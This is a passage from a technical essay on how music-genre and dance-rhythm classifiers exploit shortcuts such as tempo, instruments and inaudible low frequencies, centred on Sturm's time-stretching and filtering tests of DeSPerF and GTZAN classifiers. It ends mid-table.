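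The annotated tempo probably gives the program information it would not have with unlabelled music. Any piece has several regular pulses, and an annotator has to decide which one is the beat. Dixon and colleagues list the sambas at 138 to 247 BPM, counting eighth notes, whereas the decision tree puts them around 100. An annotator who knows that a piece is a samba can follow the convention for sambas. The 82.3% is therefore best read as the accuracy possible with a very good tempo meter that also follows dancers' way of counting, and the 50–60% as the accuracy that programs of the time reached from the sound.

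### Doubling and halving the tempo

Sturm repeated the tempo-only test with seven labels and then changed the annotated tempi before training and testing. He doubled them for cha cha, rumba and slow waltz, halved them for jive, quickstep and samba, and left tango and Viennese waltz unchanged. The program then reproduced about as many labels as DeSPerF, the neural-network classifier he was investigating. *Revisiting Priorities*, a second paper by Sturm from 2016, gives 93.6% for a tempo-only system and 91.4% for DeSPerF on the same split. The 93.6% almost certainly comes from the version with the altered tempi.

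The competition ranges show why the alteration works so well:

| Dance | Permitted tempo (BPM) | Factor | Altered tempo (BPM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samba | 100–104 | ½ | 50–52 |
| Jive | 168–176 | ½ | 84–88 |
| Quickstep | 200–208 | ½ | 100–104 |
| Tango | 124–132 | 1 | 124–132 |
| Waltz | 84–90 | 2 | 168–180 |
| Viennese waltz | 174–180 | 1 | 174–180 |
| Rumba | 100–108 | 2 | 200–216 |
| Cha cha | 120–128 | 2 | 240–256 |

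Samba and rumba, which overlapped, are now about 150 BPM apart, and cha cha is now well away from tango. Only the two waltzes still overlap, and they share a label in Sturm's version. If every recording followed the rules, this program would make no mistakes.

But Sturm chose the factors by label, so the altered tempo already contains information about the label. Without the label, nobody could tell whether to halve a tempo of 102 BPM, as for a samba, or double it, as for a rumba. Someone who knew only the factor applied to each recording could answer "cha cha" for every doubled tempo, "jive" for every halved one and "tango" for the rest. This would correctly label every recording in three of the seven classes, for a normalised accuracy of 43%, three times chance.

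*Revisiting Priorities* therefore overstates the result when it treats 93.6% as a fair score for a tempo-only system. The figure does support the narrower claim that a program would need very little besides tempo. It could tell the dances apart by tempo if something else in the sound indicated which ones to count at double or half speed. Metre might be enough for some pairs of dances, and so might a tempo tracker's own mistakes, if it made the same mistake on every recording of a dance.

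*Tango or Waltz?* uses the link between tempo and label in the other direction, to help detect tempo. Its program first identifies the metre and the dance, then uses the usual tempi of that dance to avoid reporting half or twice the true tempo. In tests on about 1,800 ballroom tracks, this clearly improved tempo detection.

### Instruments

A listener could do well on Ballroom by recognising the instruments and ignoring the rhythm. Sturm found that the bandoneon, a relative of the accordion, occurs only in the tango recordings. Several instruments occur only in the sambas, including the pandeiro (a kind of tambourine), the cuica (a drum with a squeaking sound) and whistles. Cha chas often combine piano with guiro and cowbell. Rumbas and waltzes use string orchestras, but rumbas also have chimes and conga. Jives and quicksteps often share toms and brass, but quicksteps also have woodwinds.

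It is less clear how far a program can get this way, because recognising a bandoneon in a dense, heavily compressed recording is hard. Flexer and colleagues tried a general description of timbre, the quality that makes two instruments sound different on the same note. They measured the mix of frequencies in very short slices of sound, then compared excerpts by their overall mix, ignoring the order of the slices. Accuracy was 33.4%, about twice the 15.9% baseline but far below the accuracy achieved with tempo. *Randomly weighted CNNs for (music) audio classification* (2018) reports 63.25% for a baseline built on similar measurements on Extended Ballroom, a larger and later collection. The weak result on Ballroom therefore doesn't show that timbre is a weak cue in other dance collections.

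Timbre can also improve a score that is supposed to measure rhythm. Music Machinery's *ISMIR Oral Session 6* (2009) reproduces an abstract by Tim Pohle and colleagues, who tested measures of rhythmic similarity on Ballroom and got better results when they added a timbre component. This helps with sorting dance music, but it is hard to see how the higher score could mean that the program recognised rhythm better.

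### Statistics with no obvious musical meaning

Some cues predict the labels but don't correspond to anything a musician would name. DeSPerF's 800 features for each stretch of sound form a curve between 0 and 1, with peaks at the delays after which the music resembles itself. Sturm reduced each curve to its average, its variance and the number of times it crossed 0.5. A nearest-neighbour classifier using only these three numbers was over 70% accurate.

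Sturm writes that it isn't clear what task this program is performing, but one of its three numbers may partly reflect tempo. That number counts how often the curve crosses the middle. If the curve peaks once per beat, it crosses the middle twice per beat. Over delays of up to four seconds, a piece at 120 BPM would produce about 16 crossings and a piece at 180 BPM about 24. Real curves have extra peaks from notes between the beats, so the count would be a rough measure of tempo at best, but tempo could well account for some of the 70%.

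Gouyon and colleagues had a similar problem. They summarised the gaps between note onsets with 15 numbers, left out the tempo itself, and got 79%. Gouyon and Dixon later called these numbers tempo-independent, but Gouyon and colleagues had been more careful, writing that some of them seem to be related to the pace of the music. Leaving out the tempo therefore didn't guarantee that the remaining numbers contained no information about it.

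### What the published accuracies have in common

The best accuracies published for Ballroom range from 66.9% to 96.1%, and most are between 80% and 91%. They are a poor basis for ranking systems. The 66.9% comes from Flexer and colleagues, who were demonstrating a way to combine two simple classifiers. The 82% from a 2004 contest was measured on a single split of 488 training and 210 test files, and the winner, TU Vienna, reports that no other team took part. Several of the highest accuracies came from systems that used an annotated or hand-corrected tempo.

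The experiments below are easier to compare because they all used eight labels and ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the collection serves once as the test set.

| Information given to the classifier | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Timbre | 33.4% | Flexer and colleagues |
| Rhythmic pattern without tempo | 50.1% | Dixon and colleagues |
| Computed tempo | 51.7% | Gouyon and colleagues |
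| Computed tempo, later tracker | 58.6% | Flexer and colleagues |
| Timbre and computed tempo | 66.9% | Flexer and colleagues |
| 15 numbers describing gaps between notes | 79% | Gouyon and colleagues |
| Annotated tempo | 82.3% | Gouyon and colleagues |
| Annotated tempo and the same 15 numbers | 90.1% | Gouyon and colleagues |
| All of Dixon and colleagues' features, including hand-corrected tempo | 96.0% | Dixon and colleagues |

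Dixon and colleagues also measured how much the patterns improved accuracy when added to other features. Three tempo features alone gave 84.4%, and adding the patterns and measurements derived from the patterns raised this to 87.1%. Adding the patterns to all the other features raised accuracy from 95.1% to 96.0%. Because the paper is about rhythmic patterns, a reader who saw only the 96% could easily give them too much credit, but the paper reports all of these figures.

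Ballroom can still be useful to researchers who plan for this confound. Pons, Lidy and Serra (2016) chose it for *Experimenting with musically motivated convolutional neural networks* because its labels correlate strongly with tempo, which helped them check whether networks of different shapes were learning patterns over time or across frequencies.

### A shortcut can exist without being used

Inspecting a collection shows which shortcuts are available, but a system may not use them. DeSPerF, for example, can't rely on the instruments in Ballroom because its features barely capture them.

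Similar accuracy is also weak evidence of a similar method. On recordings with unaltered tempi, Sturm's tempo-only program confused labels whose tempi overlap, as expected. DeSPerF did not make the same confusions, so it was using more information than the annotated tempo.

You can inspect a dataset and still miss a cue that a classifier uses. In *¿El Caballo Viejo?* (2015), Sturm, Kereliuk and Larsen studied a classifier of the same type on the Latin Music Dataset, which is 4.5 times the size of Ballroom and doesn't seem to have a strong relationship between tempo and label. Yet they found that changing the tempo by at most 6% could greatly lower or raise the classifier's score. They concluded that it was relying on some simple property of absolute timing, which a plot of tempo against label had not revealed.

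### How to check a collection

The following procedure needs only the recordings, their labels and, for the last two steps, the system's answers.

1. Find the earliest description of the collection and note who chose the recordings, who labelled them, and on what basis. Then list every property that might differ between labels, including technical ones such as sampling rate, loudness and file format. For Ballroom, the competition market behind the website would put tempo at the top.

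2. Listen to a sample from each label and add whatever seems to occur in only one or two of them. This is how Sturm noticed the bandoneon.

3. Measure each property in the same way for every recording, without using the label. If a person supplied the measurement, as with annotated tempo, run the test again with a computed version and report both.

4. Train a minimal classifier on each property alone. Nearest neighbour is a good choice because it has almost nothing to adjust. Use the same labels, the same training and test recordings and the same measure of accuracy as for the system under test, and include the score for always returning the most common label. Then try the strongest cues in pairs, since tempo and metre together may achieve what neither does alone.

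5. Compare the results with those of the system label by label, and then recording by recording. DeSPerF got 16 of 206 test recordings wrong. If a tempo-only program got 18% wrong and the two sets of errors were unrelated, they would have about three errors in common. Twelve would be a reason to suspect tempo, though not proof, because some recordings are hard for any method. Gouyon and colleagues found that the rumbas which tempo alone misclassified also tended to defeat a set of measurements that ignored tempo.

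6. Use the comparison to decide what to test next. If one cue gets close to the system's accuracy, that accuracy is no evidence that the system uses anything else, and the tester should change the cue in the test recordings and see whether the answers change. If every cue falls far short, the system must have something more to go on, which could be the intended concept, a combination of cues, or a confound missing from the list.

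## Changing the tempo of the test recordings

Tempo is the strongest known shortcut in Ballroom. A tester can check whether a classifier depends on it by speeding up or slowing down the test recordings. This leaves the rhythmic patterns intact, so a classifier that recognises them should return the same labels.

Sturm, Kereliuk and Pikrakis (2014), in *A closer look at deep learning neural networks*, changed the tempo of the test recordings for DeSPerF, the neural-network rhythm classifier. They concluded that it seemed accurate because tempo is correlated with the label in the Ballroom dataset. Sturm's longer 2016 study examines the classifier's parts before testing it, which makes the results much easier to interpret.

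### How DeSPerF works

Aggelos Pikrakis designed DeSPerF in 2013. It combines deep learning with "spectral periodicity features", which describe how regularly a sound repeats. DeSPerF classifiers won that year's Latin genre task at MIREX, an annual evaluation of music-analysis programs, with 77.6% accuracy. Sturm trained one on 492 Ballroom recordings and tested it on the other 206.

The program cuts a recording into ten-second segments that start one second apart, so a half-minute excerpt yields about 21. Every 5 milliseconds within a segment, it takes a snapshot of the sound and reduces it to 13 numbers, which describe the rough balance of frequencies between 110 and 4,430 Hz. It then compares this series of snapshots with a copy of itself delayed by 5 milliseconds, then 10, and so on up to 4 seconds. For a delay of l steps, the difference between the two is

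d(l) = (1/N) × √(Σ ‖mᵢ₊ₗ − mᵢ‖²)

where mᵢ stands for the 13 numbers of snapshot i and N is the number of snapshots in the shortened series. If the music repeats every half second, d(l) dips at delays of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds. Further processing turns the sharpest dips into values near 1, and the result is a curve of 800 numbers, one for each delay.

One of Sturm's examples is a waltz at about 180 BPM. Its curve has peaks about a third of a second apart, which is one beat, and its highest peaks are about a second apart, which is one bar of three beats. A person could work out both the tempo and the metre from the curve.

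The neural network that receives this curve has five hidden layers, probably more than necessary. When Sturm disabled half of the 500 units in the first layer, the results did not change.

DeSPerF has to rely mostly on timing, because it captures little about pitch or instruments. The 13 numbers blur together pitches less than about 11 semitones apart, almost an octave, so melodies and chords are lost. The distance d(l) measures how much the sound differs after a delay but not which frequencies differ, so a repeated piano chord and a repeated cowbell can produce much the same curve. The frequency range also leaves out much of the energy of bass drums and cymbals.

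The longest delay limits which patterns the curve can describe. Sturm reasons that a pattern must occur at least twice within 4 seconds. For a one-bar pattern in 4/4, that means eight beats in 4 seconds, which requires a tempo of at least 120 BPM. The limit for 3/4 is 90 BPM. A two-bar pattern in 4/4, like the one he heard in many cha chas, would need at least 240 BPM.

This requirement is a little strict. A one-bar pattern first matches itself after one bar, and a 4/4 bar is shorter than 4 seconds at any tempo above 60 BPM. A rumba at 104 BPM has bars of 2.3 seconds, so its curve can have a peak at one bar, but the peak at two bars would fall at 4.6 seconds and be lost. DeSPerF therefore receives some information about rhythmic patterns, but less for slower dances. Its design makes recognising rhythm difficult but not impossible, so answering the question required an experiment.

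### Searching for the smallest change

Playing a record faster raises both its tempo and its pitch. Time-stretching software changes the tempo but keeps the pitch. A scale of 1.05 makes a 30-second recording last 31.5 seconds and divides its tempo by 1.05. Pitch-shifting software raises or lowers every note without changing the tempo.

In *Revisiting Priorities*, Sturm describes the stretching as an intervention in a causal chain, because it breaks the link that the competition rules create between a dance's label and its tempo.

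DeSPerF labelled 190 of the 206 test recordings correctly. For each of these, Sturm looked for the smallest stretch that would make the label wrong, moving the scale away from 1 in steps of 0.01. This search is called deflation because it lowers the accuracy. For the other 16 recordings, he used inflation, which looks for the smallest stretch that would make the label right. Sturm (2014) had compared this kind of testing to the controlled experiments on Clever Hans in *A Simple Method to Determine if a Music Information Retrieval System is a "Horse"*.

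Stretching the test recordings by at most 6% was enough to make every label correct (inflation). Stretches within the same limit also lowered normalised accuracy to 14.3%, the chance level for seven dances (deflation). A 6% stretch changes the length of a half-minute recording by less than two seconds.

Even smaller changes were enough for some dances. Sturm reports that DeSPerF no longer identified the rumbas once he had stretched them by at most 3%, or about 3 BPM. He also reports speeding up a group of 12 cha chas by an average of 3.7 BPM, which put them near the top of the permitted tempo range for cha cha. DeSPerF then classified most of them as tangos.

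To correct the 16 wrong labels, Sturm had to move the recordings towards the median tempo of their dance, and he had to move them away from it to make the correct labels wrong. Pitch shifts of up to 16%, or about two and a half semitones, had little effect on the labels, as the design of the features would suggest.

### A cha cha at the speed of a tango

A cha cha at 124 BPM is in the middle of the permitted range. Scaling a 30-second recording of it by 0.96 shortens the recording to 28.8 seconds and raises the tempo to 124/0.96 = 129.2 BPM, so each beat lasts 0.465 seconds instead of 0.484. The cowbell still sounds on every beat and the guiro on one and three, so few listeners would think the band had switched to another dance.

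The change looks larger in DeSPerF's features. At the original tempo, the match after eight beats comes at a delay of 3.87 seconds, which is number 774 of the 800. After stretching, it comes at 3.72 seconds, or number 743. The peak has moved by 31 places, or a third of a beat, and nothing built into the network makes it treat a peak at 743 the same as a peak at 774 in a slower recording. It would have to learn this from examples, and Ballroom has few cha chas at tango speed.

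Sturm stretched the test recordings to many different tempi and looked for speeds at which DeSPerF would give all the recordings of a dance the same label. Between 129 and 130.5 BPM, it labelled every cha cha as a tango. He found six such ranges:

| Tempo after stretching (BPM) | Dances in the test set | Label for all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 95–96.5 | Cha cha, rumba, tango | Rumba |
| 129–130.5 | Cha cha, jive, tango | Tango |
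| 139.7–143.7 | Cha cha, rumba | Waltz |
| 144.5–147.5 | Cha cha, jive | Samba |
| 155.75–157 | Cha cha, tango | Waltz |
| 229–232 | Jive, quickstep | Cha cha |

The result in the second row holds for all 33 cha chas, 18 jives and 25 tangos in the test set, 76 recordings in total. Changing the speed of any of the cha chas could make DeSPerF label it a rumba, a tango, a waltz or a samba. This is strong evidence that DeSPerF had not learned what a cha cha sounds like. Some of the labels would be odd even for a system that measured only tempo, since neither kind of waltz is normally danced at 140 BPM.

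Sturm had predicted something stronger, that stretching any recording to about 130 BPM would make DeSPerF label it "tango". That prediction failed, as he found no tempo at which all the test recordings, from all seven dances, got the same label. Something other than tempo must have affected the labels for at least some dances.

### The worst change and the average change

Inflation and deflation both involve choosing a separate tempo scale for each recording by checking the classifier's answer. This makes inflation a best-case test and deflation a worst-case test, and searching for a scale this way can exaggerate a classifier's weakness.

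Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time at every scale, and its mistakes at different scales are unrelated. There are 12 scales between 0.94 and 1.06 in steps of 0.01, leaving out 1 itself. The chance that a recording gets the right label at all 12 is 0.9¹², or 28%, so a search for mistakes would succeed on 72% of the recordings. Inflation has the same problem. A program that picked one of seven labels at random would have an 84% chance of picking the right one at least once in 12 attempts, so turning 16 wrong answers into right ones is not very impressive by itself.

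This effect is weaker in practice because mistakes at neighbouring scales tend to coincide. Sturm also ran the same kind of search over pitch, with more scales to try, and it did little damage, so searching alone doesn't explain the collapse under time stretching.

Sturm applied the same 32 scales, between 0.85 and 1.15, to every recording, so no scale was chosen with knowledge of the answer. Across the resulting 6,592 stretched recordings, DeSPerF's normalised accuracy was 38.5%. That is well above chance but far below the 91.4% that Sturm gives for the original recordings.

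Deflation shows that, for most recordings, some tempo change of at most 6% makes the label wrong. This is enough to reject the claim that DeSPerF reliably recognises a dance by its rhythm, because a reliable rhythm recogniser would tolerate any change that small. It does not show that DeSPerF performs at chance on music that is 6% too fast. The average accuracy of 38.5% is closer to what a user should expect from recordings whose speeds vary by up to 15% in either direction. Average accuracy would presumably be higher if speeds varied by only 2 or 3%.

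The results behind the average also differed widely between dances. DeSPerF still correctly labelled about 47% of the stretched cha chas and 66% of the stretched waltzes, but only about a quarter of the quicksteps. It labelled nearly a third of the quicksteps as rumbas. This mistake makes sense because DeSPerF in effect counts rumbas at double speed, which puts them in the same tempo range as quicksteps.

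DeSPerF could have reached its 66% for waltzes without detecting the three beats in a bar. A system that measured only tempo would also label most of the slow waltzes correctly, since no other dance in the collection is slower. The decision tree that Gouyon and colleagues trained on tempo alone labelled anything below 91 BPM a waltz. A waltz at 87 BPM stays below that for every scale above 0.956, which is about two thirds of the range between 0.85 and 1.15. The close match with 66% is partly a coincidence, because the test waltzes include Viennese waltzes at twice the speed.

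Sturm also counted how many different labels each recording received. When the tempo changed by up to 8% in either direction, half of the recordings got three different labels. With changes of up to 15%, nine out of ten got between three and seven. This count is more like deflation than the average, because a label counts even if it appears at only one tempo.

### Other collections and other classifiers

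Sturm and colleagues found the same sensitivity to tempo changes of at most 6% when they rebuilt the MIREX winner with the Latin Music Dataset, the collection on which it had won. That collection doesn't tie each class to a speed as Ballroom does, which suggests that this tie was not the only reason DeSPerF was sensitive to tempo.

A classifier has an obvious reason to rely on tempo in Ballroom, because of the competition rules, but not in the Latin Music Dataset. The sensitivity to tempo there may therefore come partly from the features, which record everything at fixed delays in seconds. A network trained on them may learn the exact timings of its training examples whether or not tempo predicts the genre. That would fit the conclusion that the cue is some property of absolute timing, although a year later Sturm still could not say which property.

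MIREX divided the Latin Music Dataset into parts for training and testing. Sturm and colleagues found that two of the parts had no recordings from two of the genres, and that one of those parts had only one recording from a third genre. The accuracy that won the contest therefore deserves some caution, but this flaw gives no reason to expect the labels to change when the tempo does.

*Revisiting Priorities* compares three systems, but Sturm stretched recordings for only one of them. The other two are the tempo-only program and the imaginary waltz system. The system he tested has 800 features and a deep neural network, and he cites his earlier experiments for its results, so it is almost certainly DeSPerF again. The paper clearly explains what the experiment means but does not independently repeat it.

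In 2023, Sturm and Flexer trained seven simple classifiers, none of which is a neural network. These are a better check because they differ from DeSPerF in both features and learning method.

Sturm and Flexer changed the tempo of every test recording by the same factor, measured the accuracy, and repeated this with other factors. The classifiers' accuracy fell from about 70% to chance within a 15% change of tempo. Sturm and Flexer did not pick a damaging factor for each recording, so deflation does not exaggerate this fall.

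A tempo meter would fail in much the same way. At a scale of 1.15, a quickstep at 204 BPM slows to 177, the speed of a Viennese waltz. A rumba at 104 BPM slows to 90, the top of the range for slow waltz. Changing the tempo of the whole collection moves most dances into the tempo range of another dance, so a program that classifies by tempo will consistently get them wrong.

These classifiers' drop to chance isn't comparable with DeSPerF's average of 38.5% over a similar range, so it doesn't show that they are worse. Sturm and Flexer measured accuracy separately at each scale, and it was lowest for large stretches. DeSPerF's average includes scales close to 1, where most labels were still correct. The two tests also used different numbers of labels, eight and seven.

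The experiments cover two collections and two quite different kinds of classifier, so they show that the weakness is not limited to one neural network. But they are not fully independent, because Sturm took part in all of them and both kinds of classifier use features measured at fixed delays of up to about 4 seconds. It would be more surprising and informative to find the same weakness in a classifier whose features adjust to the length of the bar.

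There seems to be no comparable test of a genre or rhythm classifier from 2025 or 2026, so how recent designs such as ResMamba would respond is unknown. The closest evidence comes from a related task, finding the older recording from which a new track has borrowed a passage. Producers often stretch such passages to fit a new song. *Refining music sample identification with a self-supervised graph neural network* (2025) found that its program's performance differed by 16.3 percentage points between passages that producers had stretched by less than 5% and passages they had stretched by more. Newer networks can evidently still be sensitive to tempo, although this program identified particular recordings rather than dances or genres.

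Researchers also use stretching to examine networks that have not yet been trained to return labels. *On the Effect of Data-Augmentation on Local Embedding Properties* (2024) measured how far a network's internal description of a track moved when the track was stretched. Training on pitch-shifted copies of music made networks more sensitive to tempo, while training on time-stretched copies made them more sensitive to pitch. Tempo sensitivity can therefore differ between networks of the same type, and a tester should measure it again after any change to the training.

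### Whether stretching damages the sound

Time stretching can blur drum hits and add a faint metallic quality, especially when the tempo change is large. If DeSPerF were reacting to these artefacts, the experiment would measure its sensitivity to sound quality more than to tempo. Sturm used Rubber Band, a software library designed to limit such artefacts, and listened to several of the results to confirm their quality. But a person may miss flaws that a program detects, so listening cannot rule out that DeSPerF was reacting to them.

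The pitch-shifting control is better evidence that artefacts don't explain the changes in DeSPerF's labels. Pitch shifters usually stretch a recording and then resample it to its original length, so they leave similar artefacts, yet shifts of up to 16% had little effect on the labels. The pattern of labels is even more convincing. Bringing a jive from 172 BPM down to 129.5 takes a scale of about 1.33, a cha cha needs about 0.96, and some tangos need no stretching. The amount of damage differs greatly between these recordings, but DeSPerF labels them all "tango". Artefacts also can't easily explain why stretching a recording towards the usual tempo of its dance corrected wrong labels.

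Testers can also compare stretching with other kinds of processing. Won, Ferraro and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of CNN-based Automatic Music Tagging Models*, tested music-tagging networks on recordings that had been stretched, pitch-shifted, compressed in loudness or mixed with noise. A program that is disrupted by any processing should do badly on several of these, while one that depends on timing should do worst on the stretched music. Testers can also stretch a recording by a factor of 1.05 and then by 1/1.05. This restores the original tempo but keeps the damage from both steps, so a change of label could only come from the damage.

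### Whether the test is fair to the classifier

On one view, a classifier that learns from examples can't be expected to work on music unlike them. A cha cha at 129 BPM is outside what DeSPerF had learned, so its failure there would not be evidence of how it labels ordinary cha chas.

The stretched recordings are less unusual than this objection suggests. Ballroom's tangos have tempi around 129 BPM, so DeSPerF had plenty of training examples at that speed, but none that combined it with a cha cha's rhythm. A program that recognises rhythm should be able to handle this combination, just as a dancer who has only practised at competition speeds can still recognise a slightly fast cha cha. If the claim is only that DeSPerF labels recordings made at the usual speeds, the objection succeeds and the tempo test is irrelevant.

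Inflation also provides some evidence about how DeSPerF classifies unaltered recordings. DeSPerF misclassified 16 recordings whose original tempos were unusual for their dances. It classified them correctly after they were stretched towards the typical tempo, which made them more like the training data. Sixteen recordings are not many, and the search would have corrected some of them by chance, but chance corrections would not tend to be towards the typical tempo.

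Testers can avoid the artefacts of time-stretching by using unaltered recordings with unusual tempos. Several Ballroom recordings fall outside the official tempo range for their dance, and bands play the same tune at different speeds on different nights. A classifier that relies on tempo should also make more mistakes on these recordings, though there are usually too few of them to give precise figures.

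### Whether tempo is the only cue

Sensitivity to tempo does not prove that a classifier uses only tempo. Stretching a recording also changes the length of a bar, the gaps between notes, the speed of a singer's vibrato and the time a drum takes to fade, and any of these could be the cue. Sturm concludes only that DeSPerF exploits something closely related to tempo, perhaps in combination with accent or metre. Sturm and Flexer later summarised the finding as a system "recognising tempo instead of rhythm", which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports.

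A program could store real rhythmic patterns and still fail when the tempo changes. For example, it might keep a template of the cha cha pattern with every note timed for 124 BPM. At 129 BPM the notes no longer line up with the template, and a tango template timed for that speed may fit better. Sturm and Flexer leave open the possibility that their own seven classifiers work this way, writing that at best the classifiers rely on "at least tempo and rhythm".

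To find out whether rhythm also matters, a tester has to hold the tempo steady and vary the rhythm. The table of tempo ranges allows a partial test. Between 129 and 130.5 BPM, DeSPerF labelled the jives, which have swung notes, as tango, along with the cha chas and tangos, so the differences between those three rhythms did not affect its label at that tempo. But it did not label all the rumbas, sambas, quicksteps and waltzes in that range as tango. Their rhythms or some other property of their timing may explain this, but real recordings differ in too many ways to tell.

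## Inspecting a genre classifier's errors and altering the sound

No strict rules define how disco or country sounds, so a tester examining a genre classifier has no obvious cue to try first. The tester can look for one by studying the recordings that the classifier labels wrongly, because a strange mistake may hint at what it is responding to. The tester can then alter the sound without changing the genre, much as the tempo experiments left the rhythm unchanged. Sturm (2012), in *Two Systems for Automatic Music Genre Recognition*, did both with two of the more accurate classifiers of the time.

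### The two classifiers

Sturm rebuilt the first system from the 2006 paper by Bergstra and colleagues, whose method had come first in the MIREX genre contest of 2005. It describes every three seconds of music with 120 numbers, most of them about which frequencies are strong and how much that varies. A learning method called AdaBoost then builds 2,500 very simple rules. Each rule checks whether one of the 120 numbers is above or below a threshold, and votes for or against each genre. Training adds the rules one at a time, choosing each rule and its weight to reduce the total error. The scores for a stretch of music are

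f(x) = w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + … + w₂₅₀₀v₂₅₀₀(x)

where x stands for the 120 numbers, v₁(x) is the first rule's list of ten votes (+1 or −1 for each genre) and w₁ is that rule's weight. The genre with the highest total over the whole excerpt becomes the label.

The second system uses a technique called sparse representation and descends from the method of Panagakis and colleagues, whose reported accuracy of 91% turned out to be a mistake. It describes a half-minute excerpt with 768 numbers, which record how strongly the loudness in each frequency band fluctuates at eight rates, from 2 to 256 times a second. It then approximates those numbers with a weighted mix of the numbers for a few training excerpts. If the disco excerpts in the mix account for the new recording better than those of any other genre, the system returns "disco".

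Sturm cross-validated both systems on GTZAN, repeating the procedure ten times with new random divisions of the data. The AdaBoost system averaged 77.6% accuracy, and the sparse-representation system averaged 82.0%.

### Errors that recur in every run

Each of the 1,000 excerpts now had ten labels from each system. Sturm looked for excerpts that received the same wrong label all ten times, since a mistake that occurs only once or twice may come from an unlucky choice of training recordings. Among the 100 disco excerpts, the AdaBoost system made 10 such errors and the sparse-representation system made 12, with three in common.

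He considered all three forgivable. One is a La Toya Jackson song from 1991, more than a decade after disco's peak in the United States, and listeners on the music site last.fm mostly tag her as pop. Another is Evelyn Thomas's "Heartless" from 1984, which listeners don't tag as disco. The third is an excerpt from a well-known disco song, but it contains only Barbra Streisand and Donna Summer singing slowly over piano and strings, before any drums or bass enter.

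Other errors are much harder to excuse:

| Song | GTZAN label | Label in all ten runs | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA, "Dancing Queen" | Disco | Rock | AdaBoost |
| "Boogie Nights" | Disco | Pop | AdaBoost |
| "Kung Fu Fighting" | Disco | Hip hop | Sparse representation |
| "Funkytown" | Disco | Reggae | Sparse representation |
| Bronski Beat, "Why?" | Disco | Classical | Sparse representation |
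| The Beach Boys, "Good Vibrations" | Rock | Disco | AdaBoost |
| The Rolling Stones, "Honky Tonk Woman" | Rock | Disco | Both |

Some of these errors are worse than others. Plenty of people would accept "Boogie Nights" as pop. "Why?" is probably not disco, since its listeners prefer the tags "new wave" and "synthpop", but it is certainly not classical. The five most common tags for "Dancing Queen" include "disco" but not "rock".

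Sturm argues that it is fair to examine a system's mistakes even when most of its labels are right, because mistakes help to show how the system recognises disco, while accuracy shows only how often it gets the label right. This is a good reason to look at mistakes, but alone they are weak evidence. People also disagree with GTZAN's labels, and a system could have learned a good deal about disco and still fail on a few famous songs. The errors also don't identify which cue the system used. "Funkytown" might resemble the reggae excerpts in its bass, its speed or its mastering.

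The ten runs are also not fully independent, because their training sets overlap. Sturm used ten-fold cross-validation for the sparse-representation system, so each classifier trained on 900 of the 1,000 excerpts, and any two classifiers that labelled the same song shared about 90% of their training recordings. He used five-fold cross-validation for the AdaBoost system, which gives an overlap of about 80%. A mistake that recurs in all ten runs could therefore still depend on a handful of recordings that were in the training set nearly every time, even though it can't be due to a single split.

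Forgivable errors can even be evidence that a system recognises genre. Both systems labelled the La Toya Jackson song pop, which is arguably a better label than GTZAN's. A system that had learned what pop sounds like would do this, but so would one that responded to the sound of a 1991 studio. Distinguishing between these explanations requires changing the recording.

### Changing the balance of frequencies

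People recognise country music on AM radio, FM radio and cheap speakers, although each changes the balance of high and low frequencies. Sturm argued that a system able to recognise genre should cope with such changes too. He trained both systems on all of GTZAN and gave them half a minute of "Big Balls in Cowtown", a Western swing song by Bob Wills and the Texas Playboys, which both labelled country.

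He then passed the song through a set of 94 filters, each covering a narrow band between 110 Hz and about 9,000 Hz. He could switch each band on or off, and he always kept everything below 110 Hz. By changing which bands were on, he got the AdaBoost system to return all ten GTZAN labels for the same song. The sparse-representation system returned eight, all except metal and rock. Sturm got similar results with a Megadeth song, a Bel Biv DeVoe song and one of GTZAN's own blues excerpts.

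Sturm describes the changes as often minor to the ear, but some were stronger than others. With most of the bands switched on, the AdaBoost system returned disco, pop, reggae or rock, and the other system returned disco, jazz, pop or reggae. The remaining wrong labels apparently required heavier filtering. Even the milder cases seriously weaken the claim that these systems recognise genre, because a listener would not mistake a lightly filtered Western swing song for reggae.

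The 94 switches allow 2⁹⁴, or about 2 × 10²⁸, combinations, and Sturm chose among them by watching the labels. Like deflation in the tempo experiments, this shows how badly a system can fail, but not how often an ordinary equaliser would change its output.

Researchers could also train the systems on filtered copies of the music. Sturm doubted that this would help the systems learn genre more fully, and pointed out that an unfiltered recording is hard to define because everyone who makes or plays a recording filters it somehow.

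His 2014 paper on "horses" turned this kind of experiment into a general method. In it, Sturm used two experiments on three leading systems and concluded that their excellent scores did not come from musical knowledge. Gouyon, Sturm and colleagues (2014), in *On Evaluation Validity in Music Autotagging*, then set out exactly which changes are fair. They worked on programs that attach descriptive tags to music, and required a change to meet two conditions:

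- A person who would apply the tag to the original recording would also apply it to the changed one.
- The change must not shift the features of the test recordings, taken as a whole, away from those of the training recordings.

The second condition addresses the objection that a program can't be expected to handle sounds unlike its training data. Gouyon and colleagues chose the tag "vocals" because whether somebody is singing is much less debatable than whether a song is disco. They then searched for fair changes that would lower a system's score to chance or raise it to nearly perfect, and for changes that would make either of two systems beat the other.

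The testers reasoned that a trained system's ability stays fixed while they alter the recordings, so a score that can move from chance to near perfection is a poor guide to that ability. They concluded that the standard evaluation of three leading tagging systems could not show whether any of them was good, or better than another. That conclusion may be slightly too strong, because the extreme scores again come from changes chosen separately for each recording.

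### Sound below 20 Hz

Filtering reveals more when the tester has a particular cue in mind. *Analysing Scattering-Based Music Content Analysis Systems* (Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar, 2016) examines a group of classifiers with some of the highest accuracies on GTZAN, up to 91.4%. Most of them use the scattering transform. Its first layer splits the sound into 85 frequency bands and tracks the strength of each. Its second layer measures how quickly those strengths fluctuate, and a third layer repeats this step.

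The researchers first worked through the feature extractor's code to find out which frequencies each number describes. Of the 85 numbers in the first layer, 12 describe bands centred below 20 Hz, the usual lower limit of human hearing. A simple decision tree that used only these 12 numbers had a normalised accuracy of 60.4% on GTZAN, almost the same as the 61% that Tzanetakis and Cook got in 2002 with features of texture, beat and pitch.

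The full system may not use a cue that works alone, so Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues tested this too. They weakened everything below 20 Hz in the test recordings by at least 30 decibels, checked that they could not hear a difference, and ran the classifiers they had already trained. They used a random split of GTZAN and a stricter one that removes 70 repeated or distorted recordings and has no artist in both the training and test sets.

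| Features | Random split, original | Random split, filtered | Strict split, original | Strict split, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spectrum, no scattering | 78.0% | 39.2% | 53.3% | 30.1% |
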